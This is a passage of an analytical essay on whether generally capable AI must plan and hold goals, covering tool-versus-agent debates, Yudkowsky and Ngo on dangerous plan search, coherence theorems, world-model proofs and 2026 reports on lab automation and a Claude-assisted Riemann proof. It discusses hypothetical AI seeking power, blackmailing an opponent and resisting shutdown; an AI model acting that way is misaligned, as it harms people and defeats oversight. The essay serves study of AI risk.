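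The economic argument starts from what customers want. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to their destination, preferably without having to drive there. Likewise, an investor wants profit rather than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds.

A person in the process also limits its speed. Suppose people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the software doing the rest becomes s times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

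1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If h is one half, even infinitely fast software only doubles the overall speed. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

The person may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but players later picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

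This is a good argument about markets, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. But it doesn't imply that a tool is less intelligent than an agent, since the same chess program could be used either to recommend moves or to play them.

Gwern also shows that Google Maps is less purely a tool than Karnofsky suggested. So many drivers follow Google Maps and Waze that the recommendations change the traffic, and giving each driver their fastest route can slow everyone down. When people follow advice almost automatically, giving it has much the same effect as acting.

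### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because learning and thinking involve choices about what to look at next. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how moist grain can be before it spoils in storage, and each test shows only whether grain at one moisture level spoils. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range takes about a thousand tests at random levels. If the laboratory always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. For an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

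Similar choices come up throughout machine learning. A network can focus on one part of an image, or spend longer on a hard question than an easy one. A training program can select the examples that will teach a network most, and another program can design the network. Such choices matter even more for physical skills. A data set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that couldn't try things out would have nothing to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

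Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it matches the tool where action is useless and may beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. More importantly, the two could still be equally good, as Gwern notes, and even a tool that was worse than the best agent could be generally intelligent.

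The main difficulty is that Gwern counts too many things as action. Always testing the midpoint is a fixed rule, like the one in the grain-bin fan controller, and a laboratory can follow it without forecasting anything. A network that concentrates on part of an image isn't controlling anything in the outside world. AlphaGo played against itself during training, which doesn't show that the finished player has to run experiments.

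The argument is more convincing for new problems. If a disease appeared last week, no training set covers it, and a system that can't get fresh data will soon be stuck. Karnofsky's answer still works in principle, because a tool can recommend a test and a person can run it. But if the person runs every test the tool recommends, the tool is effectively acting through them, only slowly. If the work needs a million small experiments, the delay makes it impossible in practice. So a large part of the argument about intelligence is about speed, like the economic argument.

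### Drexler's many services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes another route to general capability, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or looking for faults in another system's design. One of these jobs is to develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task people want done, although no single system can do everything.

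Drexler's favourite example is translation. An AI translator might have superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry and use all of it on a single page, but its task ends once that page is translated. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would only make the service worse, so the usual argument for power-seeking doesn't apply, however much the translator knows.

Drexler's model also addresses some of Gwern's points. He separates learning from competence, which people tend to treat as one thing because humans learn and perform with the same brain. Developers can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally and install a fixed copy in every car. The driving system then doesn't need to choose what to learn.

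He doesn't expect people to do without agents altogether. In markets and on battlefields, people have a reason to hand over tactical control because fast reactions matter. He argues that strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice.

Drexler also partly answers Armstrong's worry about manipulation. Designers can have a planner rate each option by what would happen if the client chose it, ignoring how likely the client is to choose it. Google Maps, for example, ranks routes by journey time rather than by how tempting they look. This removes one incentive to mislead the client, though Drexler thinks competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

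The proposal is weakest on coordination. Suppose a company asks its AI services to design a new tractor and bring it to market within two years. The project needs coordinating, which includes deciding which service to use next, spotting a failing supplier and revising the schedule. If people do this, they slow the project down, as Amdahl's law implies. If software does it, the system as a whole makes and carries out plans for two years, even if no part of it is an agent. Carlsmith's company, with its strategy split between several models, has the same structure.

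Drexler includes coordination among the services, and he warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it. His model therefore still involves planning. At best it keeps the objectives bounded, so that the tractor project ends when the tractor goes on sale. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a more radical proposal, because it aims for intelligence without goals.

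### The 2012 forecast against the record

For some years Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly good. ChatGPT and its rivals could write, translate and program, and at first they only gave answers to their users.

In 2023, contributors to two online forums assessed which side of the debate had been right. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected, yet were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the contributor, who had expected such general ability to require agency.

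The chatbots weren't quite the tools Karnofsky had described, however. His tool scores its options in a separate step, which people can examine before anyone acts. A chatbot's network produces an answer without giving the user such a list to read. Karnofsky was right that broad ability could arrive before much autonomy, but it didn't come with an easily readable account of its reasoning, as Yudkowsky had said it wouldn't.

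By late 2026 the leading companies were delegating a lot of their own research to agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Performance depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running finished models for users).

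According to a September report from OpenAI, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour in mid-August. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people continued to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

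Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the scale behind the estimate. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

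To get these numbers, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of task types. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Because a Claude model was rating Claude's own share of the work, 26% is only a rough estimate. The upward trend is more credible because OpenAI also found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July.

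The "default picture" was wrong about what developers would build. Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy has fit the evidence better so far, because OpenAI's researchers delegate many tasks to agents but keep most of the high-level decisions. This may reflect a lasting preference for human control, or agents may just not be good enough yet at deciding what to work on.

These figures are strong evidence of demand for agents, but much weaker evidence about what intelligence requires. They could look the same even if an AI that recommends actions were as intelligent as one that carries them out, because the second saves its owner so much time. A researcher who had to type in every command a model suggested would get far less out of the same model. Developers often turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it run commands, giving it the results and repeating the process, which is close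 to replacing "show" with "carry out" in Karnofsky's step 2.

Running its own code may also make a model more capable, because it sees error messages that it might never have predicted. This is the kind of benefit Gwern had in mind. To measure it, someone could give two copies of a model the same research problems. One copy would choose its own experiments, and the other would get the results of an equal number that people had chosen in advance. If the first copy did much better, Gwern would be right that choosing data makes a system more capable. But that copy's objective could still end with the problem it was given, so this result wouldn't show that a capable system needs objectives that last.

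## An AI that only writes plans to cure cancer

Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for a plan that would cure cancer, which is much harder to produce than a route across a city. The AI only writes the plan, and people decide whether to follow it.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this kind of system in a written debate that MIRI hosted in 2021. Ngo proposed an AI that takes in a hypothetical scenario and reports the best plan for reaching some goal in it. The AI would have to reason about consequences to find the plan, but it wouldn't choose its words to achieve anything. Yudkowsky thought people greatly overestimate how much safer this makes the AI. If you give the AI the actual present as its scenario, it is planning for the real world, and that change may take one line of code. In his view, the danger comes from the search for a plan, which happens whether the scenario is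 hypothetical or real.

Even readers who agreed with Yudkowsky found the point hard to grasp. Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tried to clarify it by paraphrasing a conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. The cancer example comes from that dialogue.

### Why the search might be the dangerous part

Put together from the debate and the dialogue, the argument goes roughly like this:

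1. Some problems are hard because a solution has to get past many obstacles. Nearly every plan for curing cancer that you could write down would fail at one of them.
2. Anything that finds a working plan must therefore search an enormous space of plans for the few that would succeed.
3. Most plans that would succeed involve gathering money, equipment and influence, because these help with almost any difficult project.
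4. Most ways of gathering them are bad for people, unless something in the search rules those ways out. Human values are complicated, so ruling them out takes a long specification, whereas "whatever works" is a short one.
5. So a search powerful enough to find a cure will mostly find harmful plans, whoever carries them out.

Wentworth imagines only a list of possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. No agent chooses between them, and he doesn't mention what the AI wants. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, a cure is a very small target, and a cure that does no harm is a smaller target within it.

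If the argument succeeds, it does not need the step about objectives. Even if the AI no longer had any goal involving cancer after printing the plan, the plan would still be dangerous to follow. For instance, it might include instructions to build a second AI that does have lasting objectives.

Arnold sees two difficulties with having people read the plans and throw out the bad ones, as an optimistic researcher would suggest. The readers may not recognise a harmful plan, and they may have to read a huge number before they reach a good one. An invented example shows how these difficulties combine. Suppose one working plan in 1,000 is harmless, and reviewers approve every harmless plan and catch 99% of the harmful ones. From 1,000 working plans they approve one harmless plan and about ten harmful ones, so 91% of the approved plans are harmful. Arnold isn't sure that training the AI to write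 reasonable-looking plans would help, since it might produce harmful plans that look reasonable.

The fourth premise is the weak one. It counts plans as if the AI drew them at random from everything possible, and no real system does that. An AI trained on medical research would start from drug candidates and clinical trials. What matters is how often it proposes harmful plans and how much better those plans work. Let h be the share of its proposals that are harmful, and suppose a harmful plan is k times as likely to succeed as a harmless one. Then

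harmful share of the working plans = hk ÷ (hk + 1 − h)

If 1% of proposals are harmful and they are no more likely to work than the others, 1% of the working plans are harmful. If the harmful proposals are 20 times as likely to work, the figure is 17%, and if they are 1,000 times as likely, it is 91%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on harmful plans having a large advantage, or on the AI proposing a lot of them. This is easier to believe about plans to conquer a country than about plans to cure cancer, since doctors can already cure some cancers and nobody had to seize power to make that possible. The remaining cancers may be harder, though, and a stronger search would also consider plans less like the ones people have already written.

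### Deep and shallow problem-solving

Ngo hoped that AI could do important science well before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky doubted this, mainly because he thought hard science needs what they both called deep problem-solving.

A shallow pattern works on problems that resemble ones the system has already seen. Deep patterns are general methods, such as splitting a goal into parts or working out what will go wrong with an idea, and they carry over to unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky argued for this transfer from human evolution. Our ancestors evolved intelligence through making handaxes and dealing with one another, and proving theorems didn't help them have more children. He argued that people who prove theorems must therefore be reusing the older abilities. The transfer should also work in the other direction, so an AI that could do mathematics in the deep way would already have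 much of what it takes to manipulate people.

One commenter on the debate pointed out that people could only have observed mathematical ability in minds that also do other things. Evolution never selected humans for mathematics, so human mathematicians have to use abilities that evolved for other purposes. The same human mind can therefore prove theorems and understand people, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky. But an AI trained directly on mathematics doesn't have to rely on abilities developed for something else.

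Ngo suggested that people needed general methods because a genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to work most of it out again. He thought that if the genome could carry more knowledge, individual humans would be much worse at new tasks. A neural network doesn't have this limit. It keeps everything its training put there, so it might achieve a lot with shallower patterns. Another commenter objected that most of the genome is junk, which suggests that space isn't scarce. Somebody else replied that junk is easy to keep, while useful genes need constant selection to weed out harmful mutations. The biology doesn't settle much, but Ngo's point doesn't really depend on it, because networks can clearly store far more facts than a person can.

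Other readers asked whether "consequentialist" described what a system achieves or how it works inside. Yudkowsky told them to think about powerful ways to bring about outcomes before worrying about the mechanism, much as a physicist can understand work before understanding engines. One reader suspected that people had in fact arrived at the concept of work by thinking about engines. The mechanism does matter for the cancer plan, because a search that starts from medical practice and one that starts from every possible sequence of actions may both find a cure but would produce very different plans.

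### General intelligence as a threshold

The strongest statement of the necessity claim is a 2023 essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. It defends an outlook that it attributes to Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Nate Soares of MIRI, though it warns that they may not accept its reasoning. Its central claim is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that systems that have it work differently from all others.

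The essay supports this with two analogies. The first is Turing-completeness, which shows that some abilities have a sharp threshold. A Turing-complete computer can carry out any computation if given enough time and memory, while a machine that falls just short of this can't. The second is probability theory, which shows that some abilities have only one correct form, because a few reasonable requirements on how to handle uncertainty lead to a single set of rules.

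The world is too big for any mind to model in full, so a mind has to simplify it, treating many traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. Each level of simplification has its own rules, and nobody can know them all beforehand. A general intelligence must be able to model whatever it meets and work out what to do, without relying on a stored solution. The essay argues that this always requires an objective, because you can't work out what to do without knowing what you're trying to achieve. On this view, developers can't remove an AI's talent for plotting and keep its talent for engineering, any more than they could build a car-driving AI that handles red cars but not blue ones.

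However, the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't support the conclusion well. As the essay says, Turing-completeness is easy to achieve, and some grids of coloured cells that follow a few fixed rules achieve it without planning anything. The analogy shows that sharp thresholds exist, but not that intelligence has one or that everything above it plans.

The claim about objectives is also weaker than it sounds. The essay says that a general intelligence needn't have a fixed goal and can pursue any goal, as long as it is given one each time it is used. Google Maps needs a destination in the same way. If the essay is right, it establishes the generality and location steps, but it would take another argument to show that a general intelligence needs an objective that lasts from one task to the next.

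Ngo replies that abilities can be lopsided. Humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that human intelligence, though general, leans towards building civilisations. An AI might lean towards science instead. In the discussion under Arnold's dialogue, Ngo says that "agency" roughly means being comparatively good at the kind of task involved in taking over the world. He accepts that a sufficiently general system could do such tasks easily even if they were what it did worst, but he hopes the first systems able to do the most important science will lean towards science.

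The essay allows that general intelligence could emerge gradually. The general mechanism might at first have little computing power, and learned habits might override it most of the time, so a weak general intelligence would look much like an AI without the mechanism. This makes the threshold hard to find by observing what systems can do, and steady progress on tests wouldn't refute the claim that a threshold exists.

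But the essay does argue that scaling up the language models of 2023 wouldn't produce general intelligence, because they can only use the modules that training built and can't build new ones. For example, a model told that the made-up variable "vulpnftj" equals −1 will answer 2 when asked for 3 + vulpnftj, although it has almost certainly never seen the word. The essay's explanation is that training built a module for arithmetic with an empty slot for a variable's name, and that everything else these models do works the same way at higher levels of abstraction. The essay also argues that no AI short of general intelligence would be much use for research.

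### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo's reply to Arnold's dialogue was to leave every line of it in place and change the task. In place of "cure cancer", he tried:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably do what people intend)
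- take over the galaxy

He said the argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. He thought it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it holds for the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way in each case, so something other than the wording has to explain why it holds for curing cancer, as it does for the galaxy, when it fails for chess.

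A human may need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but Ngo argued that an AI might need less. He said humans are badly designed for many kinds of abstract thought, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess, and the same might be true of curing cancer. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky drew the line between safe and dangerous tasks so that the dangerous ones are those Einstein can do but most people can't.

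One commenter replied that most programs you can imagine writing for these tasks would need to search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as programs already did for chess, the only one of the tasks they could do at the time. This supports the case for planning, although some later chess networks have no programmed search, and any looking ahead they do happens in their internal activity. But it makes the argument about danger harder to defend, because if chess programs plan and are harmless, planning alone can't be what makes the cancer plan dangerous.

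The same commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Building a billion-dollar company is also hard, but it is closely tied to the real world. Ngo found this sensible but questioned where tasks become dangerous. Danger might begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky, and nobody had given a reason to prefer one answer. Another commenter admitted that no one knows the exact threshold, but offered a version of the company example that should be above it. A program might make a billion dollars by trading shares very well, but to sell a real product in a crowded industry it would have to outwit its competitors, and a program that could do that would be close to being able to outwit people in general.

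Others argued that even chess is dangerous if the AI is general enough. A person who badly needed to win a game would get hold of a strong chess program instead of studying openings. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might tell you to ask your opponent, a grandmaster, how the trip to Madrid went, because the grandmaster had an affair there and would lose on purpose if you seemed to know about it. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do such things. But such an AI would misbehave on nearly any task, so the example is very weak evidence about how agentic the first AI that can do a given task has to be. A system can win very often without being highly agentic, even if more agentic systems would win more often.

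The formula for harmful plans helps show where the disagreement lies. When a chess program can choose only legal moves, none of its options hurts anyone, so h is zero however hard it searches. Nearly every plan for taking over the galaxy is harmful, so h is close to one. Curing cancer falls somewhere in between, depending on h and k, which nobody has measured. Both would probably change with the design of the AI as well as with the task. For example, an AI asked to cure cancer by choosing among ten thousand given molecules has far fewer plans to consider than one asked only to cure cancer.

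### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One of Ngo's substitutions, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, became real in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies precise estimates of how many primes there are up to any given size. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had worked on with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) adds that Alpöge used an internal AI model and that the proof covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

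*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own account, which includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding full-scale setting. Claude then made dozens of startling contributions and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

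One of those contributions concerned theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, using an argument in which a function equals zero several times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, so Alpöge and Claude were looking at chains of theta lifts, with each link standing in for one repetition. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for studying the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million.

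Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the AI needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and argues that a true general intelligence wouldn't have needed it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the human guide's expertise. This is a good reason not to call Claude an autonomous mathematician, but a weaker reason to doubt its ability, because Claude was ahead of its guide by the end.

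People could trust the proof without understanding it. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and one wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within about a day that the code compiled and that it proved exactly the statement experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

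For the Riemann hypothesis, people could write down precisely what they wanted and have a program reject everything else, so it hardly mattered what sort of search had produced the proof. The oracle's cancer plan has no such safeguard, because nobody can write "cures cancer and harms no one" in a form that a program could check a plan against. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that a problem can be extremely hard without its solution being dangerous to use, but it doesn't settle whether a plan is safe to use when people have to judge it for themselves.

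On the generality step, Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis looks right so far, because no account of the proof describes Claude seizing resources or deceiving anyone to get it. The commenter who relied on the problem's isolation from the world expected the same, so the result doesn't favour one of them over the other. It does count against another commenter, who predicted that an AI would gather resources before attempting anything so difficult. But that commenter made an exception for an AI that already has enough resources, and Anthropic may have supplied enough.

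This case is harder for the threshold essay to explain. If Claude is below the threshold, then an AI without general intelligence has helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, which the essay's view of research assistants rules out. If Claude is above it, then a general intelligence worked with a mathematician for six weeks and its other abilities didn't suddenly leap afterwards. One could reply that Claude is a weak general intelligence that hasn't yet developed its full abilities. That is consistent, but it makes the threshold much less useful as a warning.

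Yudkowsky took the proof as very bad news. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a company revealing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade but made by a process that could go further. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's worry could come true even if Williams is right, since AI research involves a lot of mathematics and coding. But his worry is that developers can apply the training methods to one subject after another. It doesn't require that learning to prove theorems also teaches a machine to manipulate people.

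The location step is harder to assess. Somebody or something had to decide which results to prove, and in what order, across 17 million lines, so the combination of Alpöge, Claude and the Lean software almost certainly did some planning. Alpöge clearly did some of it. Claude's proposal about the chain could have come from comparing several approaches and predicting where each would lead, or from a trained sense of what usually works, and the proposal would read the same either way. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity while it worked.

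As for objectives, Alpöge chose the problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same problem in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* to illustrate the danger of a single-minded AI, which is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude did nothing like this, but it couldn't have, so this is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August 2026, is a little more informative. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it found a different new result on the way, volunteered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. An AI that cared only about proving the Riemann hypothesis would have had little reason to do any of that.

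## What theorems about goal-achieving agents prove

A theorem about intelligent systems might show how all of them have to work, which a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't do. If someone proved that any system able to do enough different tasks must plan, that would settle the generality step. If the proof also showed that the planning happens inside the finished system, it would settle the location step too.

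### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. The definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorems because those theorems weight every possible problem equally.

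Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. It works in a loop:

1. Consider every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discard those that conflict with what has happened so far.
2. Weight the remaining programs by 2^(−length), and use the mixture to predict what would follow from each possible course of action.
3. Take the first action of the course with the highest expected total reward.
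4. Observe the result and start again.

AIXI combines a predictor with a planner. No computer can run it, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which will ever finish.

An agent can get a near-perfect Υ score without planning, because Υ depends only on the policy, which is what the agent does after each possible history. A table listing AIXI's choice for every history would get the same score as AIXI without predicting or comparing anything.

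A defender can correctly reply that such a table wouldn't fit in the universe. Just 300 yes-or-no observations allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system has to compress its choices into something much smaller, but that could be a rule instead of a planner. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Large heaps allow far too many games to list, but mathematicians have known since 1901 how to find a winning move whenever there is one. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and chooses a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. A program that calculates its move this way plays perfectly without looking ahead. No such rule is known for chess, and we can't tell from a definition of intelligence whether acting well in the wider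 world is more like Nim or more like chess, because that depends on the world.

### Coherence arguments

Other arguments, called coherence arguments, start from preferences. Suppose an AI manages a grain store and would pay £1 to swap its wheat for barley, £1 to swap the barley for oats and £1 to swap the oats for wheat. After three trades it has the same wheat and £3 less. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from circular preferences like these to explain why people should expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and expected utility. Coherence arguments assume that a sufficiently advanced AI won't throw away things it values, and conclude that it will act as if it maximises expected utility. People often add that such a maximiser would probably seek power and resist shutdown.

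The best-known theorem behind these arguments comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome some probability. If an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value those preferences always maximise:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
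- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a small enough chance of getting Z instead of X won't make it switch to Y.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this implies little about behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Karnofsky also noted, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to the twitch it would make at each moment and 0 to any other action. The robot always gets the highest possible score, though it isn't trying to bring anything about.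 AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

The trick works because the function scores the robot's whole history, including its own movements. A function that could score only the state of the world, such as the amount of grain in the store, would rule out much more behaviour. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't restrict what the preferences are about, so the argument also has to assume that the AI cares about outcomes in the world. Training might make this true, since developers often reward AIs for results, and a system that trades in circles gets worse results. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, and Shah agrees that people will probably build some, but the reason comes from how people train AI, not from the theorem.

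*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, but as a pressure rather than a logical requirement. Such a pressure could act on the grain-store AI, which would have a reason to make its preferences coherent once it noticed it was losing money. This depends on the AI already caring about money, whereas the twitching robot has nothing it cares about losing.

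The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, also objects to the mathematics. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves what the argument requires, which is that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk ending up worse off by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

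Thornley thinks people overlook the completeness condition. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still can't choose, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences.

Someone could try to exploit the gap by offering you the egg for free. You pass because you don't prefer it to the album. They then offer you a choice between the album for free and the egg for a dollar, and you take the egg. You have paid a dollar for something you could have had for nothing. You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you've already turned down. After passing on the free egg, you would take the album, which doesn't go against any of your preferences. Thornley shows that this policy protects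 an agent from every trap of this kind, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would choose later. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has offered similar traps for agents that violate the other three conditions, but they all assume completeness.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't maximise expected utility, but it does plan, because it has to look ahead through a series of trades. The twitching robot maximises a utility function without planning. Repairing the coherence theorems completely would therefore not show whether a capable AI has to plan.

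### The good regulator theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is much weaker than the claim it is famous for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call that policy a model, but a deterministic policy can ignore the state altogether. A controller that always leaves the heating on would count as a model of the house, although nobody could use it to predict anything about the house.

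### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error.

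The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. In one example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

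The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would repair or report the fault 80% of the time, one with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent was built or trained, or whether it reasons.

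The proof gives a procedure for finding the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a worn button opens a door 70% of the time, and you want to learn this figure by watching a robot that lives in the building. You give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- move left first, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times
- move right first, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times

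The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. When k is 6, a perfect robot moves right, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, it moves left, because the door has a 62% chance of opening seven times or fewer. Since the robot switches at 7, you estimate the probability that the door opens as 7/10.

A less competent robot can choose wrongly when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.5, it only has to pick an alternative that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it can switch only at 6, 7 or 8. If you ask the same kind of question about every state, action and result, you get a complete world model.

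Each attempt at the door adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the outcome, and the first move adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general, if P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
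|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

In the last row, δ = 0.9, so the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it does at least that well on goals with 501 sub-goals, its choices contain as accurate a model as those of a perfect agent whose goals have at most 51.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 51 could still have an error of about 0.006, six times P, so an agent can be very good at goals of this length and know almost nothing about how likely a one-in-a-thousand disaster is.

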